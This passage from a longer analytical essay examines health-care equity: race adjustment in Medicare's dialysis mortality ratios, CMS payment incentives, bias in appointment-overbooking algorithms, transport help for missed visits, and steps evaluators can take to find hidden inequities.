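Suppose 18 of a clinic's patients die in a year. If the model predicts 20 deaths, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.90 and the clinic looks 10% better than average. If the model predicts 16, the ratio is 1.13 and the clinic looks 13% worse. With so few deaths, chance could explain either result, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.42 in the first case and from 0.67 to 1.78 in the second.

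Including race in the model makes dialysis clinics with many Black patients look worse. Black patients on dialysis have a lower average death rate than other patients, so including race lowers the number of expected deaths at these clinics, perhaps from 20 to 16. Disadvantaged groups usually have worse health, in which case the adjustment would raise the number of expected deaths and help the clinics that treat them.

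Researchers don't fully understand why Black patients survive longer on dialysis. Suggested reasons include genetics, better nutrition, and the possibility that Black people whose kidney disease progresses to failure are healthier than others at that stage. Unequal access to transplants may also contribute, because White patients get transplants at a higher rate and transplants take relatively healthy people off dialysis. *Black ethnicity predicts better survival on dialysis despite greater deprivation and co-morbidity* found that Black patients also survived longer at a British centre, where they were poorer and more often had diabetes.

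### The published case for including race

In *Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*, Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues explain why Medicare's model included race. Many of them worked at the University of Michigan centre that calculates the ratio for Medicare, so they were defending their own method. They calculated the 2010 ratios for 5,920 clinics with and without adjusting for race and ethnicity. In the tenth of clinics with the highest share of Black patients, deaths were 7% below the expected number without the adjustment (a ratio of 0.93) and 6% above it with the adjustment (1.06).

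Leaving race out would therefore have made these clinics look better than average. When the researchers included race and calculated separate ratios for Black and non-Black patients, both ratios tended to rise with a clinic's share of Black patients, more steeply for non-Black patients. Something about these clinics or their surroundings seems to have been bad for all their patients.

The result depends on how the model estimates the effect of race. Kalbfleisch and colleagues first compared patients of different races within the same clinic, then compared the clinics. An invented example with two groups of clinics shows why this matters. In both groups, Black patients die at three-quarters the rate of White patients. But clinics in group B, where most patients are Black, have death rates 10% higher than in group A for patients of either race.

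| | Clinics in group A | Clinics in group B |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 800, of whom 160 die (20%) | 200, of whom 44 die (22%) |
| Black patients | 200, of whom 30 die (15%) | 800, of whom 132 die (16.5%) |
| All deaths | 190 | 176 |
| Ratio without race | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Ratio with race, comparing all Black with all White patients | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Ratio with race, comparing patients within clinics | 0.96 | 1.05 |

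When the adjustment leaves out race, the more dangerous clinics look safer. Comparing all Black patients with all White patients corrects most of the error, but it attributes some of the clinics' poor results to race because most Black patients attend the worse clinics. Only comparing Black and White patients within the same clinic recovers the true 10% difference.

Comparing all patients at once can distort scores more when race makes no difference within a clinic. Suppose 20% of patients die in group A and 25% in group B, whatever their race. The correct ratio for group B is 1.11. A model that compared all Black patients with all White patients would predict more deaths among Black patients and give group B a ratio of 1.07, hiding over a third of its excess deaths. The National Quality Forum has a general policy against adjustments that hide disparities in this way, but it approved the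 dialysis measure in 2011 based on the argument for comparing patients within clinics.

That method can't detect every inequity. If every clinic gave its Black patients worse care than its White patients, the model would attribute the resulting deaths to race and include them in every clinic's expected deaths, so no clinic would stand out.

A high mortality ratio does not prove that a clinic gives bad care. In the clinics with the most Black patients, average household income in patients' postcodes was about $39,000, compared with $50,000 elsewhere. Poverty could therefore explain some of the extra deaths, although adjusting for the socio-economic status of patients' postcodes barely changed the results for race. The clinics' own income may matter too. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study of 7,194 clinics in which each 10% increase in patients with commercial insurance was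 associated with an 8.3% lower mortality ratio. *Comparing dialysis centre mortality outcomes across Australia and New Zealand* also adjusted for race and found no association between a centre's mortality and how well it followed several treatment guidelines. A ratio above 1 is a reason to investigate both the clinic and its district, because the cause may lie outside the clinic.

### What happens when race disappears from the data

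In July 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one that clinics complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. It is not yet clear how the agency will calculate future mortality ratios.

In a study published in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2026, Kalli Koukounas Green, Amal Trivedi and colleagues used data on 6,895 clinics from 2017 to 2020 to simulate leaving race and ethnicity out of dialysis mortality calculations. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026), clinics with more disadvantaged patients generally had worse ratings when the model included race and ethnicity. When the model left these out, the gap between those clinics and clinics with fewer disadvantaged patients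 nearly disappeared.

| Clinics | Simulated change in mortality rating |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest shares of Black patients | 27% moved to a better category |
| Those with the most socially disadvantaged patients | Nearly 22% moved to a better category |
| Those with fewer disadvantaged patients | About 15% moved to a worse category |

The same patients died in both versions, but someone who saw only the new ratings could easily think that care had become more equal, even though CMS did not present the change in data collection as a fairness fix. A clinic that used its rating to decide where to invest might also drop plans for improvement. But a better rating could help a clinic in a poor district keep its referrals, and so its income.

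The ratings probably have a limited effect on where patients go. AJMC reports that many patients start dialysis at the clinic where their kidney specialist mainly works, even when its quality is low. The mortality ratio is also a small part of Medicare's public star rating. CMS's *Dialysis Facility Quality of Patient Care Star Rating TEP Summary Report* (2026) explains that the agency averages scores within four categories and then averages the categories. The mortality ratio is one of four measures in its category, so it normally counts for one-sixteenth of the total. The main programme that cuts payments for poor quality does not use the ratio.

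Losing the data on patients' race may do more lasting harm. Without it, Medicare can neither adjust for race nor report deaths separately for Black patients. The National Kidney Foundation, the American Society of Nephrology and the American Nephrology Nurses Association have asked CMS to restore the questions about race and ethnicity (*Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*).

### A payment experiment that penalized clinics with poorer patients

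Home dialysis can give patients better results and quality of life than dialysis at a centre, but someone in insecure housing may have nowhere to keep the machine and supplies. In 2021 CMS began the End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) Treatment Choices model, an experiment to encourage home dialysis and transplants for people with kidney failure. The agency chose 30% of the country's hospital regions at random. It raised or cut payments to dialysis clinics and kidney doctors there according to how many of their patients used home dialysis, joined a transplant list or received a kidney from a living donor.

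At first, the scores did not account for patients' circumstances. *Social Risk and Dialysis Facility Performance in the First Year* (2024) examined 2,191 participating clinics. The researchers gave a clinic one point each for being in the top fifth by share of Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients from very deprived neighbourhoods, and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Among the 491 clinics with at least two points, 18.5% received a financial penalty, compared with 11.5% of the 1,071 clinics with none. The largest penalty, a 5% cut, applied to 2.4% of the first group and 0.7% of the second. None of the clinics with two or more points earned the top bonus.

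The random draw decided which regions took part, not which clinics treated poor patients, so it can't show why clinics serving poor patients scored worse. Some may have done less to offer home dialysis, but penalties could make it harder for them to improve. According to Healio's *CMS penalized clinics in ESRD demonstration with patients at greater social risk* (2024), the researchers noted that these clinics often have low profit margins and weaker systems for improving quality. The largest payment cut was due to rise to 10% by 2026.

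At Medicare's 2026 base rate of $281.71 per treatment, a patient who has dialysis three times a week brings a clinic about $43,900 a year. A 5% cut would cost a clinic with 60 such patients about $132,000 a year, which could pay for one or two nurses.

In 2022 CMS added a Health Equity Incentive, which scored clinics separately if at least half their patients had Medicaid alongside Medicare or received Medicare's low-income subsidy. *Dialysis Facility Performance after Health Equity Scoring Incentives*, by Koukounas, Dixit and colleagues, compared clinics' performance in 2021 and 2022. It used a slightly different set of clinics from the earlier study, so some of the 2021 figures differ.

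| | Clinics with two or more points | Clinics with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized in 2021 | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| Penalized in 2022 | 16.2% | 20.9% |
| Patients on home dialysis in 2021 | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Patients on home dialysis in 2022 | 15.3% | 17.1% |
| Patients on a transplant list or with a living donor's kidney in 2021 | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| The same in 2022 | 19.2% | 19.5% |

The difference in penalties shifted by 11.8 percentage points in favour of the clinics with more disadvantaged patients, but 9.4 of those points came from more penalties for the other clinics. The remaining 2.4 points came from fewer penalties for the clinics with more disadvantaged patients, a drop small enough to be chance. CMS had also changed other scoring rules, so the incentive may not account for the whole shift. The gap in home dialysis hardly changed.

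The incentive therefore made the penalties look fairer without making treatment more equal. Clinics that avoided a cut still benefited. Rachel Patzer, who worked on the study, told TechTarget, in *Health equity incentive in P4P model needs adjusting*, that payment systems should recognize these clinics so they can keep meeting their patients' needs. One year is also a short time to change how patients receive dialysis.

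The experiment as a whole had little effect on treatment, so it is a weak test of equity incentives. CMS's *Medicare Program End-Stage Renal Disease Prospective Payment System Payment for Renal Dialysis* (2025) reports that home dialysis grew no faster in the chosen regions than elsewhere from 2021 to 2023, although training for it increased. Transplant listing did not change either, and the net cost to Medicare was $99 million, according to preliminary figures. CMS ended the experiment on December 31, 2025. If rewards and penalties didn't increase home dialysis in general, a fairer way of distributing them was unlikely to increase it among poor patients.

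### Which approaches keep the gap visible

Medicare could treat clinics with poorer patients more fairly in several ways, and some would hide less than others.

| Approach | Can people still see the gap? |
|---|---|
| Adjust the score for race or poverty | Partly: comparing patients within clinics preserves differences between clinics but hides differences that occur inside every clinic |
| Report results separately for each group of patients | Yes, if each group is large enough |
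| Compare clinics that have similar patients | Not from the grade alone |
| Pay more to clinics with poorer patients | Yes, if the published score stays the same |

Separate results for Black or poor patients show most directly whether they are dying at a higher rate, but these results are unreliable for small clinics. If 5 of a clinic's 18 deaths were among Black patients, one more death in that group would raise its ratio by a fifth. Medicare could reduce this problem by combining data from several years or many clinics, as Kalbfleisch and colleagues did when they grouped clinics by their share of Black patients.

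Comparing similar clinics is reasonable for awarding bonuses, because each clinic competes with others facing similar conditions. But in 2022 a clinic with 15.3% of its patients on home dialysis was average among clinics with the most disadvantaged patients and below average among those with the fewest. A reader who saw only "average" would not know that the two groups of clinics differed. CMS could avoid this by publishing the percentage next to the grade. Under the 50% threshold, a clinic where 49% of patients have low incomes also has to compete with the richest clinics.

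Extra payments could help clinics respond to poverty, for example by hiring a social worker or paying for transport. Medicare already adjusts its dialysis payments for patients' age, body size and some illnesses, and pays more to rural clinics and those that give few treatments. Health Policy Alternatives' *End-Stage Renal Disease Prospective Payment System Final Rule for 2026* (2025) lists no adjustment for patients' poverty.

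CMS normally offsets such additions by lowering the base rate for all clinics. If clinics with the poorest patients provided a fifth of treatments, and Medicare paid them 5% extra, the base rate would fall by about 1%, or $2.79 per treatment. Those clinics would end up with about $11 more per treatment. Someone would still have to check that the clinics spent the money on care, and publishing their unadjusted results would help. Higher payments would not immediately help communities that, according to HealthDay, have no dialysis facility within a 30-minute drive, though they might make it easier to open one.

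Medicare's best option is probably to pay clinics with poorer patients extra and publish results separately for each patient group. Doing both would support those clinics without lowering the standard of care their patients can expect. If CMS also adjusts the score, it should publish results with and without the adjustment so readers can tell a change in the formula from a change in care.

### The equity measures that Medicare dropped

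The main payment programme for dialysis quality, which can cut a clinic's payments by up to 2%, is dropping three measures starting in payment year 2027. One recorded whether a clinic had made commitments to health equity. Another recorded whether it screened patients for social needs, such as help with food, housing or transport, and the third recorded how many patients had those needs. Together they made up half of a category worth 10% of the total score.

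CMS argued that the measures' costs outweighed their benefits. The measures recorded only totals for each clinic and did not show whether anyone had helped the patients. Many commenters on the proposal agreed, saying that the social-needs measures reflected patients' poverty more than the quality of their care. Others objected that losing the figures would make disparities harder to track and address.

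A clinic could have earned full credit for screening patients without arranging any help, such as a bus ride, so dropping the measures does not directly take help away from anyone. But the share of patients with unmet needs would have helped explain why one clinic had more deaths or less home dialysis than another. CMS also removed the equity and screening fields from its patient registry at the end of 2025, according to MyCROWNWeb's *Removal of Facility Commitment to Health Equity and Patient Social Drivers* (2025).

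Clinics may still screen patients and help them. Medicare could also compare results by income, using its records of who has Medicaid or a low-income subsidy. Comparisons by race will become harder as new patients enter the records without their race listed. The revised survey of dialysis patients keeps a question on race and ethnicity, but it covers their experience of care, so it cannot fill the gap in the mortality data.

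## Changing the decision rule or changing the conditions

A clinic that learns which of its patients lack transport can change the rule that assigns their appointments, or it can make the journey easier, for example by paying for a taxi or opening on Saturdays. Changing the rule is usually cheaper and quicker, but it doesn't help a patient without a ride get to the clinic.

### How overbooking lengthens Black patients' waits

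Missed appointments leave doctors idle, so many clinics book two patients into one slot and expect one of them not to come. Newer scheduling software predicts each patient's chance of attending. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain that the software then looks for the timetable that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. That timetable puts the patients least likely to attend into the double-booked slot or the one straight after it.

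Their example has five patients and four half-hour slots. The table adds invented chances of attending, and the waits follow from those.

| Slot | Patients | Chance of attending | Average wait for those who attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 90% | None |
| 9:30 | D and E | 50% each | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:00 | C | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:30 | B | 90% | 3.75 minutes |

If D and E both come, C and one of them each wait half an hour. In the example, C, D and E are Black and the other two patients are not. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than other patients, and found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer.

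The predictions behind such a schedule can be accurate. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the difference in attendance largely to low income, which is more common among Black Americans. They add that a bad experience may make a patient less willing to return, and another missed visit would raise that patient's predicted risk.

### What a fairer schedule changes

The researchers tested four fixes. Two changed the predictions and two changed what the scheduling software tries to minimize.

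| Fix | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance of attending | None | 14% |
| Predict attendance without postcode, employment and similar facts | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

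Minimizing the wait of the worst-off racial group worked best. It nearly matched the efficiency of the original schedule because it kept the accurate predictions and changed only how the software used them. Leaving out postcode and employment worked less well because a patient's record of missed visits still correlates with race.

None of the four fixes gives anyone a way to reach the clinic. Black patients who attend would wait less, which helps those losing pay while they wait, but at first the same people would probably miss the same visits. A manager who saw only the waiting times might conclude that the clinic now served both groups equally well.

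The race-aware schedule and giving every patient the same predicted chance of missing an appointment both equalize waits, but only the race-aware schedule keeps the racial gap in attendance visible. Under that schedule, the clinic still has a list of the patients it expects to miss their appointments, and anyone who compares the list by race will see the gap. Giving everyone the same predicted chance replaces the list with a single average.

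### Help with the journey

*Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation* (Shekelle, Begashaw and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 studies of free rides, bus tickets and similar help. It cites an estimate that transport problems cause at least a quarter of missed clinic appointments, so patients might still miss many visits even with perfect transport.

In a pooled analysis of seven of the studies, help with transport lowered the odds of missing an appointment by 37%. At a clinic where patients miss 36% of visits, that would bring the rate down to about 26%. The three controlled trials among the seven are less conclusive. Together they suggest a 29% reduction in the odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 56% reduction to a 14% increase. The insurer Humana paid for the review, and one of its employees co-authored it.

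One of those trials offered free ride-share trips to 394 patients on Medicaid and compared them with 392 who received no offer. About 36.5% of each group missed their appointments. Only about a fifth of the patients offered a ride took one, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering rides than about the effect of taking them. An observational study of a similar offer had much more promising results. The share of appointments kept rose from 54% to 68% in the group offered rides and fell from 60% to 51% in the comparison group.

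Bus tickets did better in a trial of 2,044 women with abnormal cervical smears, raising the odds of returning for follow-up by 48%. These women had a specific and worrying reason to come back, which may be why a small incentive worked. Patients booked for a routine check-up may have less reason to rearrange their day, even if the journey is free.

There is little evidence on more convenient appointment times. In one English trial, clinics received £1,500 each to make visits easier, and some scheduled appointments around the bus timetable. The trial had only 34 patients, too few to show much about attendance.

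Video and phone appointments remove the need to travel. In *Closing the gap*, an observational study, patients had 63% lower odds of missing a telehealth appointment than an in-person one, though some of that difference may come from which patients chose telehealth. Among telehealth appointments, Black patients still had 29% higher odds of a missed visit than White patients, and Hispanic patients had 70% higher odds. Travel is therefore unlikely to be the only barrier. Poor internet access, work and child care can also keep someone from a video call.

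### Using the same predictions to offer help

A clinic can also use its attendance predictions to decide whom to help. At MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, researchers identified patients with at least a 15% chance of missing an appointment and phoned a random selection of them. Staff offered transport or a telehealth visit to anyone who mentioned a barrier to attending. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reports that the calls improved attendance, especially among Black patients, and that the clinic kept making them after the trial.

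Phone calls don't always reduce missed appointments. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a hospital that tried to call patients at high risk of missing an MRI scan. The patients it tried to call missed 21.9% of their appointments, compared with 22.0% in the control group. People who answered the phone missed fewer than people who didn't, but they may have been more likely to attend anyway. The staff in this study reminded patients about the scan, whereas the Cleveland staff could also offer a ride. That might explain the different results, though the studies also differed in their patients and appointments.

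Automated reminders are cheaper. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* reports a trial with 54,066 patients. High-risk patients who received two reminders missed 20.5% of visits, compared with 24% to 25% for those who received one. However, *Nudging New York* reports that reminders had a minimal effect in New York City health centres. The best predictors of a missed visit there were whether the patient had an assigned clinician and how far ahead the appointment was. A health centre can change both by hiring staff and shortening its queue, without changing anything about the patient.

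### What counts as a social determinant

If the cause of a gap lies in a place or an institution, evaluators need a way to measure it there. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that fairness researchers have concentrated on race, sex and similar attributes of individuals and have neglected the conditions around them. They define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions:

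1. It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or a hospital, so everyone in that context has the same value.
2. Social forces, such as funding and policy, account for much of the difference between one context and another.
3. If the variable is an average or a percentage over a group of people, someone must have defined the group independently of the people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil qualifies, but a postcode doesn't, because it is only a label and a city can't improve it the way it can improve the air or schools in the area. The third condition excludes measures like the racial make-up of a redlined district, because the makers of the old US redlining maps drew the boundaries around residents of particular races. The racial make-up of a postcode area meets the condition, because the postal service drew the boundaries for delivering mail.

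By this definition, a district's bus service is a social determinant, but a patient's record of missed visits is not. Scheduling software uses the record and treats it as a fact about the patient.

People of the same race and sex can live under very different conditions. Using California census data, Tang and colleagues found that Black women's median income was $38,000 in areas with low scores on the Area Deprivation Index, $23,800 in areas with medium scores and $18,800 in areas with high scores. An algorithm that performed equally well for Black women and White men could still perform badly for Black women in the poorest areas.

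### Earlier breast screening in poor areas

Tang and colleagues also studied about 54,000 breast screening records from 2012 to 2022, covering around 45,000 patients at OSF HealthCare, a US health system that serves both cities and rural areas. Among White women, those in the most deprived areas were on average more than three years older at their first screening than those in the least deprived areas, and the medians differed by almost five years.

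The health system used the same screening guideline everywhere, so different advice can't explain the gap. Poor transport or a shortage of nearby clinics might explain it. But the women in poorer areas may have been generally older, and some women may have had an earlier scan elsewhere or before 2012. The gap was among White women, so a check that compared Black women with White women would have missed it.

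The researchers then simulated what would happen if women in poor areas began screening as early as women in rich areas. They created 100,000 simulated people per region, aged 20 to 99, and used national cancer rates to decide who developed breast cancer and when. They gave 10,000 screenings to the poor region and drew each person's age at first screening from the real records. They counted a cancer as detected early if the person's first screening came at or before the age when her cancer began.

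The simulation produced an average of 1,367 early detections with the poor region's actual screening ages and 1,461 with the rich region's ages, about 7% more from the same number of screenings.

Tang and colleagues say they don't intend these results as causal claims about structural barriers. The simulation assumes that women start screening earlier and doesn't test whether a bus route or a new clinic would lead them to do so. It also assumes that everyone keeps up regular screening after the first visit, which a woman with unreliable transport may struggle to do. It counts early detections, so it doesn't show how many women would live longer.

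### Fairness by race and gaps between places

A fairness fix based on race can leave large gaps within particular areas. Tang and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data, then required them to give Black, White and Asian people favourable predictions at similar rates. In the simplest model, this reduced the largest gap between the groups from 13.0 percentage points to 1.2.

The largest racial gap in favourable predictions was 0.8 percentage points in the least deprived neighbourhoods, 5.9 in the middle group and 11.1 in the most deprived, where the model gave favourable predictions to 56.6% of White people and 45.5% of Asian people. Five of the six models the researchers tested had their widest racial gap in the most deprived areas. Adding the deprivation index as an input didn't reliably help, and in this model it widened the gap in those areas to 17.6 points.

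They also use college admissions to show how a quota based only on race can disadvantage poor applicants from other groups. The US Supreme Court ruled out strict racial quotas in 1978, so the example illustrates a principle rather than current practice. Their model has a rich region and a poor one, with minority applicants relatively concentrated in the poor region. Within each region, applicants of every race are equally well prepared.

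Suppose 200 minority and 800 non-minority applicants compete for 100 places. In proportion to their numbers, minority applicants would get 20 places, but a quota gives them 1.5 times as many, or 30. The theorem says that a non-minority applicant from the poor region will need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region unless, at some score,

share of rich-region applicants who reach it / share of poor-region applicants who reach it ≥ q / (1 + (1 − q) × m / n),

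where q is the quota multiplier, m is the number of minority applicants and n is the number of non-minority applicants. Here the right-hand side is 1.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 200 / 800), or about 1.71.

If rich-region applicants are never more than 1.5 times as likely to reach any score, the condition is not met and the poor non-minority applicant faces the higher bar. If they are twice as likely to reach some score, that result is not certain. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota becomes more likely to create a new injustice as the regions become more equal.

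The paradox depends on an assumption that a racial quota doesn't require. In the proof, the college admits the same share of applicants from each region within a racial group, which in this example is 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of the others. That already gives applicants from the poor region a lower cut-off score than applicants of the same race from the rich region. If the college instead used one cut-off score for each racial group, non-minority applicants from the poor region would always need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region, however unequal the regions were.

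The underlying concern holds even without the paradox. If an addiction programme reserved extra nurse calls for Black patients, a White patient who lives at the end of the same bus route would get no extra help and would compete for fewer calls.

### Two objections

Some researchers might say that a social determinant is technically another sensitive attribute, because a developer can treat rich and poor areas as groups and train a model to perform equally well in both. Tang and colleagues reply that they want to find out what produced the differences between areas, whereas such methods try to make predictions robust to those differences. That describes their purpose fairly, but the objection is partly right about the arithmetic, since a hospital can calculate an algorithm's sensitivity by neighbourhood in the same way as by race.

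Asking how a patient would fare if their race were different is not the same as asking how they would fare if the clinic were closer, which is a change someone could make. Some might say that causal measures of fairness already cover neighbourhood conditions, because the estimated effect of race includes the effect of living where many Black people live. But that estimate leaves out the burden on White residents of the same district. Tang and colleagues see no conflict in principle between the two approaches and expect researchers to combine them.

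### When changing the penalty beats changing the cut-off

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, use mathematics to compare a change of decision rule with a change of conditions. Their example is mortgage lending. Each applicant has some probability p of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Paying on time raises a borrower's future probability by k, and paying late lowers it by c × k. The number c measures how harshly the system punishes a late payment, for example through the borrower's credit score. The expected change for an approved borrower is

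k × (p − c × (1 − p)),

which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c).

Suppose k is 2 percentage points and a borrower has a 60% chance of paying on time. If c is 2, approval lowers that chance by an average of 0.4 points, so relaxing the cut-off to include this borrower would do harm. If c is 1, approval raises it by an average of 0.4 points. A more generous cut-off can therefore help people when penalties are mild but hurt them when penalties are harsh.

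Zhang and Hosoi assume that the lender must use the same cut-off for everyone and that the advantaged group has better repayment prospects at every level. They conclude that a common cut-off will either preserve the inequality or reduce it by harming the better-off group without helping the other. One of their formal results is stronger, that no common cut-off can narrow the gap, but it fails in a simple case. If everyone in the advantaged group had a 50% chance of paying on time and everyone in the other group had a 30% chance, a cut-off of 40% would expose only the advantaged group to a harsh penalty, which would narrow the gap by making that group worse off.

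They then simulated three policies: changing only the cut-off, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. The same budget could cut the penalty twice as much if it was spent on one group instead of everyone. The best policy depended on the starting conditions and on how much the policymaker valued equality relative to overall repayment. Policymakers who cared mostly about equality often did best by changing only the cut-off, since that could equalize the groups by making the advantaged one worse off. Those who cared more about overall repayment tended to prefer reducing the penalty for the disadvantaged group.

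The researchers also applied the model to Massachusetts mortgage data, using a rough estimate of each applicant's risk of late payment. When penalties were high and the policymaker could reduce them a lot, reducing them for everyone worked best. When penalties were already low, the choice of policy mattered little. The recommendation for small budgets is unclear because the paper describes it both as changing only the cut-off and as lowering the penalty for one group.

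These comparisons are illustrations more than estimates. The model reassesses every borrower in each round, leaves rejected applicants unchanged and omits outside events. The printed formula for a policy's value also counts the size of a change in repayment but not its direction, so making people worse off could raise a policy's value. If the simulations used that formula, they may too often have favoured changing the cut-off.

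The idea of a penalty applies to health care better than the numbers do. In the scheduling case, a patient who misses a visit gets a worse slot next time. Some addiction programmes might discharge a patient after several absences. A programme that let people return without starting again would make a missed bus less harmful, even if it kept the same dropout model and cut-off.

### Fair selection into a programme that may not work

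A fairer rule or a new service can fail if the help patients get doesn't improve their health. For example, predicting illness instead of cost would give sicker patients, many of them Black, more places in care-management programmes, but whether their health improves depends on what the programmes do for them.

A programme in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to help people with complex medical and social problems after they left hospital. Staff visited patients at home, helped them manage their medicines and went with them to appointments. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran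 from about 6 percentage points lower in the programme group to about 8 points higher.

Hospital admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount among patients receiving usual care. Patients probably joined the trial at an unusually bad time and many would have improved anyway, so the programme would have looked like a success without a control group.

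The trial tested one care management programme on very ill people and mainly measured readmissions, so a different programme might help patients at an earlier stage. But a hospital that directed patients into a programme like Camden's could allocate places perfectly fairly and still not keep anyone out of hospital. One possible reason is that a nurse can book an appointment or help with a form but can't supply housing the city lacks.

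It is also uncertain whether help with transport improves health. Shekelle and colleagues found too little evidence to tell. In one study, a change in how Medicaid arranged rides slightly reduced avoidable hospital admissions among adults with diabetes but not among children with asthma. In another, 150 older people received unlimited free rides for three months, at a cost of about $500 a month each. Neither their daily step counts nor their scores for depression and life satisfaction changed significantly.

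### Cost, speed and the power to act

The changes a clinic can make by itself are mostly the quickest and cheapest. The last row of the table is a rough judgement, since none of these studies estimated the cost of a bus route or a building.

| Change | Who can make it | Cost | When it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer overbooking rule | The clinic or its software supplier | About 1% of schedule quality | At the next software update |
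| A second automated reminder | The clinic | Very low | Within days |
| Free rides to appointments | The clinic or an insurer | Averages of $14 to $67 in four studies | Within weeks |
| A new bus route or a second site | The city, the bus company or the hospital board | Much higher | After months or years |

An extra visit costs a clinic more than the price of a ride, because many patients who accept a ride would have come anyway. If 100 patients take $30 rides and 10 of them would otherwise have stayed home, the clinic pays $3,000 for 10 extra visits, or $300 each. If the clinic uses its attendance predictions to find a group in which 30 of the 100 would have stayed home, the cost falls to $100 per extra visit. Deleting accurate predictions for the sake of fairness would therefore make it harder for a clinic to change conditions.

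A clinic has little reason to delay the overbooking fix, since it costs almost nothing and the clinic itself causes the longer waits. Rides are worth trying where patients say transport is the problem, preferably with a control group because results have varied so much between studies. The clinic cannot provide the bus route itself, but on Young's account of structural injustice it still shares a duty to press for it. Its attendance records, mapped by neighbourhood, would give the city a reason to consider the request.

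Overbooking software could weaken a clinic's financial reason to help patients attend. Every missed visit leaves a doctor idle and may cost the clinic a fee. Good software fills most of those gaps with other patients, so the clinic loses less when someone can't get there, and a fairer version also removes the complaint about waiting times. Hospital boards could offset this by spending part of the savings from overbooking on rides for the patients the software predicts will miss their appointments.

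## How evaluators can find and report a hidden inequity

A hospital board that has to choose between adjusting its software and paying for rides needs to know where ill people drop out on the way to treatment. A fairness check on the algorithm covers only one part of that route. An evaluator, who might be a hospital analyst, an outside researcher or a regulator, can cover the rest in seven steps:

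1. State the gap in outcomes between groups and its suspected causes.
2. Check the algorithm's target against a measure of need that doesn't depend on access to care.
3. Compare the people in the data with the people eligible for care.
4. Count the people who drop out at each stage from illness to treatment.
5. Compare the fairness fix with a change in access.
6. Follow patients' outcomes after the fix goes into use.
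7. Report what the fix leaves in place and who is responsible for it.

The first four steps should come before anyone chooses a fix. An evaluator who starts with the algorithm's error rates will tend to define the problem as whatever those rates measure.

### Stating the gap and its causes

The evaluator should first describe the inequity in terms of patients, such as "54% of ill people in group A get treatment, compared with 20% in group B". The evaluator then lists the suspected causes and, for each one, a result that would count against it. If distance is the cause, people who live further away should miss more appointments, even within a single racial group. If they don't, distance is probably the wrong explanation. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to settle for a cause just because the software can address it.

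Patients and staff are the best source of suspected causes. Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes to write questions about algorithms, including who helped develop an algorithm and whether patients had asked for it. They applied these questions to scores used to track bowel disease in children and found that clinician researchers had designed the scores without patients. Fatigue matters a great deal to these patients, and they often have it even when a score classes their disease as mild. An evaluator who used such a score as the outcome could find two groups equal even if the children in one group were too tired for school.

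This step can also fail if the evaluator compares the wrong groups. Chakradeo and colleagues note that even in Denmark, people with Crohn's disease who live far from a major hospital might get treatment late. A comparison by race and sex would miss such a delay, so evaluators should also compare patients by travel time and, in the United States, by insurance.

### Measuring need and finding missing people

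In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people each have 200 who are ill, but doctors have diagnosed 180 of them in group A and only 100 in group B. To discover that doctors miss more cases in group B, an evaluator needs a measure of illness that doesn't require a visit to a doctor, such as a blood test offered to a random sample of residents. If 200 people in each group take the test and 40 are ill, the evaluator can estimate that each group has between about 150 and 250 ill people.

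The sample will be misleading if the people who refuse the test are also the ones who never see a doctor. Some measures of need are also unreliable. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that families with low health literacy may under-report a child's symptoms, which lowers the child's score and can delay treatment. A questionnaire would be open to the same under-reporting, which a blood test avoids.

In the third step, the evaluator compares the hospital's patients with a list of everyone it is supposed to serve, by age, neighbourhood, insurance and travel time. If the hospital has records for 90% of adults in one district and 60% in another, the evaluator looks for missing patients in the second district.

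Evaluators need to make the same comparison for the people whose data shaped the algorithm. Danish doctors judge the growth of every fetus against Scandinavian reference data, and Chakradeo and colleagues warn that this can misclassify healthy babies from ethnic minorities as too small or too large. They also describe SCORE2, a heart-risk score calibrated to average risk in four European regions. In the Netherlands, it performs worse for people of low socio-economic status or non-Dutch origin.

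The list of eligible people may itself be incomplete, since an insurer's list leaves out the uninsured and a census can miss people with no fixed address. A method that ecologists use to count animals can help. With two separate lists of ill people, the estimated total is

people on the first list × people on the second list / people on both.

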